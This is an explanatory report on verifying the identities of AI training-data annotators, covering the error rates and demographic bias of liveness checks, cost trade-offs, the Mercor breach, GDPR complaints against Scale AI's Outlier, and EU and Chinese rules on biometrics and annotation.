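Some of the people these products rejected would have passed on a second attempt. They didn't learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to move to a brighter room and try again, as a job applicant would. On the other hand, Fatima and colleagues excluded everyone who gave up before finishing all five tests. The study can't show how many applicants would refuse to start once a platform asked for their passport, and some people have good privacy reasons to refuse.

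The Department of Homeland Security tested selfie and liveness products in a trial that ended in April 2024. A few performed well and most showed weaknesses, Biometric Update reported in 2025. The products may have improved since then, but the choice of vendor still matters. A product that costs 50 cents less but rejects an extra 5% of honest annotators is not worth the savings if those annotators are hard to replace.

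Other applicants have no document to photograph. The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* estimates that more than 800 million people lack official proof of identity, though over half of them are children. About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have an official ID, but in nine countries there, fewer than 70% do. In the United States, one in ten adults has no valid driving licence or state identity card, according to the *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025).

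These figures give a rough replacement for the 60%. If a check rejected 10.5% of the people who had a document, as the best product in the American test did, about 72% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa would pass, which is below the 78% the example project needs. In the United States, 81% would pass, or 84% if the platform also accepted passports.

Requiring ID probably excludes a smaller share of annotators than of all adults, because people without an ID often can't get the phone service or bank account that online work requires. In many developing countries, about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card. Biometric Update reports that the most common obstacles to getting an ID are cost and travel. A data company that badly needed speakers of a particular language could help pay for their documents.

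Giving people a second way to pass also helps. People in the United States who can't or don't want to verify their identity online with Login.gov can visit one of more than 18,000 post offices, which turn away only 1% of visitors for lack of valid evidence. A data company with annotators in 50 countries has no such network, but it can have someone review the failed checks. iDmission advertises manual review at 50 cents per case, so reviewing the 105 people out of 1,000 whom the best product would wrongly reject would cost about $50.

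### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

False rejections change who does the judging as well as how many. One product in the study by Fatima and colleagues rejected 15.8% of participants overall, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin tones. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than others. The remaining three showed no statistically clear differences between groups, but one of them rejected more than half of all participants, so a check can show no clear bias and still be inaccurate.

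Identity documents are also unevenly distributed. In Niger, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have an ID, so a project that requires one there would overrepresent men's opinions even if the software worked perfectly.

Face comparison software can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or it can falsely match photographs of two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on image quality. Too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin can cause them, so better instructions for taking the photograph should help. False matches also happen with excellent photographs, for example because the algorithm was trained on too few faces from a particular group.

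In 2019, NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-rejection rates differed less. It expected smaller gaps from the most accurate algorithms, which made far fewer errors overall.

False matches matter most when a platform searches its records for duplicates. In the earlier example of a 300-person project, an honest newcomer had a 0.03% chance of matching a stranger. If the project recruited only people from a group with a false-match rate 100 times higher, the chance would be 3%, and the platform might accuse anyone falsely matched of already having an account.

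### Why expert work can carry the cost

Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The highest of these advertised rates are unusual. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports Mercor's own figures in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor says pay on its platform averages $111 an hour, with lawyers earning $60 to $150 and doctors $110 to $250. It puts the industry average for AI trainers at $31, and pay for simple tasks at $12 to $25. Some workers in Europe report earning as little as €3.

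The next table uses the break-even formula to show how long an annotator has to work before a check pays for itself. It includes pay but not handling costs.

| Check and improvement in the usable share | At $15 an hour | At $111 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 check, 70% → 90% | 21 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| $1.50 check, 90% → 91% | 9 hours | 73 minutes | 20 minutes |
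| $25 meeting, 70% → 90% | 5.8 hours | 47 minutes | 13 minutes |
| $25 meeting, 90% → 91% | 150 hours | 20 hours | 5.6 hours |

If an expert spends two hours on each task, even a very small improvement covers the $1.50 check within the first task. Someone who does a single five-minute task at $15 an hour earns $1.25, which is less than the check costs.

A platform can afford to check identity even for short tasks if it spreads the cost over many of them. The average Prolific worker in Sehgal's study had made about 1,750 submissions, so a $5 check would have added less than a third of a cent to each. A credential that annotators can take from one data company to another would spread the cost further, because each company would otherwise pay to check the same person again.

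The vendor's fee doesn't include the annotator's time. If a check takes ten minutes and the data company pays for that time, it adds $2.50 for an annotator earning $15 an hour and $67 for one earning $400. With the larger improvement, the annotator has to work for 35 minutes to recover the ten minutes, whatever the rate of pay. The added cost is still small for an expert who stays for weeks.

Losing the expert is more serious. Mercor's chief executive claims that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. If a project needs 20 civil rights attorneys and the software wrongly rejects two, there may be nobody to replace them. A $25 meeting costs less than four minutes of such an attorney's time, so a data company should offer one before it turns anybody away. Expert projects can easily afford checks but struggle to replace people who are wrongly rejected,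 while general projects with long waiting lists can replace people easily but find checks harder to afford.

### Deadlines and bonuses

Time pressure can undo any improvement in quality. In the American survey, more than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. On the project that bianet describes, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and annotators lost their pay for tasks that ran over. Both sources rely on workers' accounts, and a union campaigning for better conditions ran the survey. The accounts are evidence of time pressure, but they don't measure how many errors it causes.

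Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour and spends four minutes on each label, which makes 15 labels an hour at $1 each. The developer then cuts the time to three minutes and gets 20 labels an hour at 75 cents each. If the usable share falls from 90% to 67.5%, the annotator still produces 13.5 usable labels an hour, so the developer has gained nothing, and the usable share is lower than the 70% it had before it verified annotators.

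A smaller fall in the usable share would look like a saving, so shorter deadlines are tempting. But quality control doesn't catch every mistake, and the reviewers may be in a hurry too. If they miss the extra errors, the usable share appears unchanged while the labels get worse.

Bonuses for speed can be more damaging because they reward the annotators who take the least care. If the developer pays $1 per label plus 25 cents for finishing within three minutes, an annotator who takes four minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who takes three earns $25. The easiest way to earn the bonus may be to paste the task into a chatbot. If everyone earns the bonus and the usable share of labels falls to 70%, a usable label costs $1.79, compared with $1.43 before the developer introduced checks or bonuses.

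Verified annotators have the same reason to hurry as other annotators. A bonus for correct answers to gold questions gives them a reason to be careful, but they also need enough time. In Wen's experiment, extra pay for correct verdicts didn't make up for the reviewers' lack of time.

### Whom to check, and when

A developer can verify everyone's identity at the start, check only accounts that look risky, wait until annotators have finished a trial period, or check a small panel of auditors. The best choice depends partly on how many annotators leave early. Suppose 1,000 people join the example project, 800 stop after five labels, and the other 200 produce 100 each. Suppose also that a check costs $5 per attempt and raises the usable share of later work from 70% to 90%.

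| Policy | If everyone passes | If 60% pass |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $1.43 each, 16,800 usable labels | Not applicable |
| Check everyone at the start | $1.34 each, 21,600 usable labels | $1.50 each, 12,960 usable labels |
| Check after five labels | $1.21 each, 20,600 usable labels | $1.26 each, 13,760 usable labels |

Waiting to verify annotators saves money because the developer doesn't pay to check 800 people who are about to leave. If everyone passes, the developer gives up 1,000 usable labels by waiting. If 60% pass, waiting both saves money and yields more usable labels, because the developer keeps the trial work of people who would have failed a check at the start.

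However, somebody who opens a new account after every five labels would never face the check. To guard against this, a developer can keep trial labels out of training until the account passes. It still has to pay for those labels, and it loses the trial work of honest people who fail. A trial period is also unsuitable for confidential projects, because a stranger sees the material before the check. Checking everyone at the start usually makes more sense for expert work, where people stay longer and a check costs little compared with their pay.

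Risk-based checking focuses on suspicious accounts, such as those that share payment details or a device. If 2% of accounts are duplicates, random $5 checks cost $250 per duplicate found, assuming a check always detects a duplicate. Checking only flagged accounts cuts that to $25 if 20% of them are duplicates. Login.gov uses a version of this policy, repeating the full check after five years or when it suspects fraud.

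Mercor also checks some people more closely than others. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video interview with an AI for every applicant, screen-sharing for a small percentage, and time-tracking software for everyone it hires. According to Mercor, the software has caught some workers using AI to critique AI, which an identity check at the start would have missed.

The warning signs used in risk-based checks can be misleading. Relatives may share a device, and strangers may share an internet connection, while a careful fraudster will avoid both. Honest people who live in crowded households or use shared computers would then face more checks, each of which could wrongly reject them. A developer can estimate how much fraud its warning signs miss by also checking a small random sample of accounts that raised no suspicion.

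An audit panel is the cheapest option. The 75-hour random audit in the earlier example would cost roughly $8,300 at Mercor's average rate. If ten people share the work, a $25 meeting with each adds 3%. The developer can afford to check the panel repeatedly, give it enough time and help anyone who wrongly fails a check. The panel can estimate how often the other annotators' labels are wrong, but not how many people produced them. A developer that relies on majority votes or peer prediction therefore still has to check the other annotators for duplicates.

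## What do identity checks expose annotators to, and what does the law say?

An identity check leaves copies of an annotator's passport and face with a data company or its supplier, sometimes for years after the annotator stops working. Thieves can steal those copies, and the company may collect more than it needs. European law already limits what companies can do with face data. From December 2026, it should also stop platforms from searching their records for a worker's face, which is the most direct way to find duplicate accounts.

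### The breach at Mercor

At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident and linked it to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs use AI models from different companies. Attackers had inserted malicious code into the tool, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. In its first statement, Mercor didn't say whether the attackers had taken contractors' data. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have about four terabytes of material from Mercor, including identity documents and recorded interviews.

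Contractors soon sued, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect their personal data. The claims about faces, voices and passports come from the plaintiffs and the attackers, who want a ransom and so have reason to exaggerate. But Mercor certainly collects sensitive material, since every applicant has a video interview.

Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI was investigating but had not stopped its projects. The clients worried that the stolen files might reveal their training methods. A pause may protect a client's secrets, but it doesn't help an annotator whose passport has leaked, and it can leave that annotator without paid work.

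### Why a leaked face is hard to replace

People can replace a leaked password and use a different one for every service, but they have to use the same face for their bank, their phone and every data company they work for. Even if a company replaces the numerical template that its software computed from a photograph, a thief can still use the photograph itself.

A liveness check should reject a stolen photograph held up to a camera. A stolen recording of a long interview is more dangerous because it shows the face moving and includes the voice, which gives a thief good material for a deepfake. If the thief also has the passport scan, the deepfake will match a real document. A breach at one data company could therefore weaken identity checks at all the others.

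There is already a market for such identities. For AlgorithmWatch's investigation, *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posed as a Spaniard called Bartolome. A seller called Felix began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, using Bartolome's phone number and an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home, because Outlier looks for disguised locations. Outlier sent a code by text message and then asked for photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. Felix claimed to obtain ten false accounts a day, and the group where he found Bartolome had about 1,000 members.

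The experiment supports the view that Outlier has a real fraud problem, but it doesn't show how many accounts get past the ID check, and Felix's figure is a seller's boast. The experiment also shows that renting out your identity is risky, because some of the buyers who receive your documents are likely criminals.

Annotators' identity data can be stolen for as long as a company keeps it. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's policy allows verification data to stay on file for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. Someone who signed up, passed the check and never got a task could still have images of their passport and face stolen two years later.

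### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform. The complaints rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Each is on behalf of one worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator leads, and the four regulators could reach different conclusions.

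The complaints about identity checks concern Persona, a verification company that also works with Mercor. Workers have to submit an identity document and a video of their face. Social Mag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d’Outlier* reports that the worker in the French case then had to repeat some of the checks at irregular intervals. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* calls the process invasive. According to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, noyb also objects that Persona may collect location, addresses and credit data. Credit data could help confirm that a person exists, but it's hard to see why a platform would need it again at each later face check.

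Four workers also asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and the complaints say none received an answer, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. The French worker got an acknowledgement from Persona but no data. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply, or three if the request is complex and the company explains the delay. If the complaints are accurate, even the three-month deadline for the last request had passed by the end of August.

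A separate complaint concerns trackers, which are small programs that report what a person does on a website. noyb alleges that trackers from companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. The Straits Times reports that the complaints list up to 19 trackers, and that these trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements. DiPLab, a Paris research group that supported the complaints, found that one of the resulting files could be turned into a video of a whole work session.

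La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports that DiPLab's evidence came from 35 Outlier contributors in 12 European countries who shared their computers' network traffic. This shows that some sessions sent data to outside companies, but not how many of Outlier's 900,000 registered contributors were affected. Ghostery, which makes tracker-blocking software, independently lists 32 trackers on Outlier's website, with Facebook's appearing about 51% of the time and TikTok's about 47%. Those figures may mostly reflect the site's public pages. Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) points out that sending data to an advertising company doesn't prove that the company used it to target anyone.

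If the allegation is true, Outlier would not be unusual. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring products, and all nine shared identifying data, such as names and email addresses, with third parties.

### Scale's reply

Scale rejected the complaints on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. It describes its tools as standard ones for verifying identities, preventing fraud, protecting confidential projects and paying people accurately. Scale says it doesn't sell workers' personal data to third parties or use it to train its customers' models.

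Scale also answered criticism of how Outlier organises its work. It said contributors know their pay rate before they accept a task, and that the rate depends on their skills, the project and where they live. Some projects use a separate tool to record time and screen activity, which contributors opt in to and switch on themselves. The reported reply doesn't address the unanswered access requests.

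Fraud prevention justifies some of these practices much better than others. Outlier has good reason to compare a worker's face with a passport, and some reason to do it again later, because people rent out accounts. An advertising tracker from TikTok or LinkedIn does little to show who is working. Scale can truthfully say that it doesn't sell data while still sharing it. Popular AI notes that Outlier's policy describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. A regulator could therefore accept the identity checks in principle and still find the trackers unlawful.

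Like Mercor's time-tracking software, the screen-recording tool can catch a verified annotator using a chatbot. According to an August 2026 notice described by Popular AI, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. At that rate, a 29-hour week would produce about 1,740 screenshots, which could include private messages or information about other people. Scale says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days and video after 90, with exceptions, and that the tool can't use the webcam or microphone.

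Scale emphasizes consent, but its notice says it doesn't rely on consent under the GDPR for screen monitoring. It instead claims a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers who refuse the monitoring tool can stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

As of early November, no regulator had ruled on the complaints. A result is likely to take at least several months, according to taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs*. If regulators find serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

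### When European law allows a face check

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless a listed exception applies. A photograph counts as biometric data only when software turns the face into measurements that can identify someone or confirm who they are. An employee who looks at a passport during a video call is therefore handling personal data, but probably not biometric data.

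Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. A data company could rely on a national law that authorises the check, if there is one. Otherwise, its most plausible exception is the worker's explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and it may not be valid if a person has to accept unnecessary processing to get a contract or if the company has much more power than they do.

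Workers on Outlier may find it hard to refuse a face scan. La Nación reports that the contributors in DiPLab's study earned an average of €1,214 a month on the platform, and that many depended on it for 70% to 100% of their income. If refusing the scan means losing that money, Scale will struggle to show that workers consented freely.

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* provides for face checks at sign-up and at regular intervals afterwards, but says that users may have a choice of verification method in certain circumstances. Consent to face-check software would mean much more if every worker could choose a video call with a trained person instead. But the call costs more, and a platform with many short-term workers would probably resist offering it.

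A proposed GDPR amendment, part of the EU's Digital Omnibus, would make some checks easier. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* quotes a new exception for confirming someone's identity when the biometric data or the means needed for the check are under that person's "sole control". For example, an annotator's phone could compare their face with a template stored only on the phone, then send the platform a yes or no. A system in which Persona analyses the video and keeps the files for up to two years would probably not qualify. The proposal suggests that Article 9 already covers one-to-one checks, because they would otherwise need no exception.

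### The ban on searching for a face

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, is stricter about searches. EU countries must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers self-employed people as well as employees and applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. A company like Outlier, which assigns paid tasks to individuals online and uses automated systems to manage them, appears to fit the directive's definition of a platform.

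Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing their biometric data with other people's data in a database (one-to-many identification). The ban applies from the start of recruitment and has no exception for consent. According to the directive's preamble, platforms may still compare a worker's face with data that the same person provided earlier (one-to-one verification), if the GDPR allows it.

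The ban probably covers searching faces for duplicate accounts, although no court has decided the question. A platform could argue that it only wants to know whether a newcomer already has an account, not who they are. But a match would identify the newcomer as the holder of an existing account, and the software would have to search a database of other workers' faces to find it. If the ban does apply, platforms cannot use the most reliable method for catching an annotator in the EU who uses two passports.

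Comparing just two accounts is a harder case. Suppose two annotator accounts are paid through the same bank account, and the platform wants software to compare the holders' faces. The comparison looks like permitted verification if both accounts belong to one person, but if they don't, the platform has compared one worker's face with another's. It can't know which it is doing until it gets the result, so a cautious platform would ask a trained person to talk to both account holders.

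People could also compare the photographs by eye, which may fall outside the directive's ban on automated systems. A project with 300 annotators has 44,850 possible pairs, which would take about 62 hours to check at five seconds each, and a project with 3,000 annotators would take about 6,250 hours. People also make mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, and a regulator might regard manual comparison as a way around the law.

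Platforms can still reject a document number they already have on record, or investigate accounts that share payment details. An independent issuer could also check that each person is new and give the platform only a pseudonym for the project. Article 7 restricts labour platforms, so it might not cover an issuer that serves many purposes and makes its own decisions. But a platform couldn't avoid the ban by hiring a contractor to do the search.

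The issuer would still need an exception under Article 9, most likely explicit consent. Consent is more credible if annotators can choose among several issuers, but someone who enrols with four issuers can open four accounts, which violates the requirement of one account per person. A non-biometric alternative from the same issuer would reduce this conflict, provided the issuer can still recognise people it has already enrolled.

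The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. According to Popular AI, under Outlier's screen-monitoring notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases on the basis of a single picture. Once the directive is in national law, a person would have to decide on the suspension. That person needs enough time to consider the case, or the review becomes another quick approval of a model's suggestion.

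### Does the AI Act require proof of who oversaw training?

Ontology presents signed annotator identities as a way to satisfy auditors, and the EU's AI Act is the law most likely to support that claim. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. These rules cover both human oversight and annotation, but in separate articles that concern different people.

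| Part of the AI Act | Whom it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | The developer of a high-risk system | Suitable management of training and test data, including annotation and labelling |
| Article 14 | The developer | A design that lets people effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

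Article 14 concerns the person who can stop a hiring system from rejecting an applicant, not the annotators who helped train it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent people. Neither article requires the developer to prove who judged the training data.

Article 10 comes closer, because it requires developers to examine their data for bias and to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers also have to describe their labelling procedures in the required technical documentation. They could do that with instructions, sampling plans and accuracy tests, without naming the annotators or showing that each account belonged to a different person.

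The AI Act requires some of the people who oversee or test AI systems to be identified, but it has no similar requirement for annotators. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify them. This proves who exercised oversight, but the rule covers only one kind of system, and only when it is in use. The Act also requires the people responsible for test reports on high-risk systems to sign them, but these could be a few of the developer's own staff.

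These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply in August 2025. They require developers to document their training data and publish a summary of it. Developers of the most capable models must also describe their adversarial testing. These rules don't require a list of verified annotators either.

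However, a developer that voluntarily claims more may need better evidence. If it tells a regulator that 50 independent doctors judged its medical answers, but five people ran the 50 accounts, the statement is false. The AI Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, so the law could make verification useful without requiring it.

The Act may protect annotators more directly than it ensures their reliability. Its high-risk list includes AI systems that evaluate job applicants, assign tasks based on people's behaviour, or monitor their performance. A data company's AI interviewer could well qualify. If so, its supervisors will need the competence and authority that Article 26 describes, and the company will have to tell annotators that it is using the system on them.

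### China's rules for annotators

China regulates the annotators' work more directly. Article 8 of its 2023 interim measures for generative AI services requires developers to write clear annotation rules, train annotators, assess label quality and check a sample for accuracy. A national standard on the security of annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but a regulator can still use such standards to judge whether a company is meeting its legal duties.

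TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that came before the national standards, says that developers should test annotators before letting them work, retrain and retest them periodically, and suspend those who no longer qualify. Annotators should have enough time, and no one should both annotate and review on the same task. At least one reviewer has to approve every safety-related annotation.

The rule about time conflicts with bonuses that Outlier offered, according to a DiPLab researcher's interviews. The Straits Times reports that workers could earn $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even an annotator who worked all 24 hours would have had just over seven minutes per task.

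Separating the roles also gives developers a reason to look for duplicate accounts. Someone with both an annotator's account and a reviewer's account can approve their own mistakes while the records show two people.

The Chinese documents contain more detailed requirements for how annotators should work than the AI Act does. They don't show how well companies follow those requirements, and "safety" has a different meaning in a system where labels are also used to enforce political restrictions. Well-trained annotators can still apply a bad labelling rule consistently. But a developer elsewhere could adopt the requirements on testing, time and separate review without adopting the labelling rules themselves.

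### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor can ask for better records without a new law. A developer can require them in its contracts with data companies, and most of the useful records contain no names.

| Question | Useful record | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Could the annotators do the task? | Test and gold question results for each pseudonym | Someone else or a chatbot took the test |
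| Did they have enough time? | Instructions, deadlines and time spent on each task | The annotator left the task open without working |
| Did different people annotate and review? | Separate project pseudonyms from an issuer that rejects duplicates | One person rented a second identity |
| How many people judged? | The number of pseudonyms, with the issuer's estimated error rate | The issuer missed duplicates |
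| Did people judge before seeing a model's answer? | The order in which the screen showed the material | The annotator used a chatbot on another device |

The auditor should also ask how the data company chose the records it hands over. If the company provides records only from projects that passed quality control, the audit will overstate the quality of its work as a whole.

An independent party could make these records harder to change without storing the work itself. Each time an annotator submits a judgement, the platform sends that party a salted hash of it, along with the time and the annotator's project pseudonym. To check the records, an auditor gets the judgements and salts from the developer and recomputes the hashes. A changed label no longer matches its original hash, and a deleted one leaves an entry with no corresponding judgement. The records don't show whether a label was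 correct or whether the platform logged it honestly.

The independent party can also allow a check without revealing everyone's identity. Suppose 5% of the accounts on a project are used by someone other than the account holder. An auditor who contacts 59 account holders chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those accounts. The issuer could arrange the 59 conversations and leave the other annotators anonymous. Someone who has rented out their account may lie convincingly, so the auditor could ask each account holder to explain some of the judgements submitted under their pseudonym.

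Pseudonyms protect annotators less well than they used to. Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments* reports on research that used language models to automatically link pseudonymous writing to real people. Annotators who write rubrics and long explanations may reveal their profession, employer or habits of phrasing. Giving them a new pseudonym for each project won't help much if a model can recognise their writing. The independent party should therefore hold only hashes, and the developer should limit access to the text and delete it once it's no longer needed.

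Such records can also remain personal data, because somebody can connect the pseudonym to a person. Wolters Kluwer asks whether employers could exploit a proposed definition under which the same data may be personal for one company but not for another. Under that definition, a developer might claim that annotators have no privacy rights over the records it holds, since only the issuer knows their names. A contract could give annotators access to their records and a way to correct mistakes, whatever the legal definition.

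The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Outlier keeps verification data for at most two years, so an auditor in the fifth year may find the labels but have no way to confirm who passed a check. Keeping every passport and face video for ten years would solve that, but it would leave annotators' data exposed for longer. The issuer could instead keep a signed statement of the date, method and result, and delete the images soon after the check.
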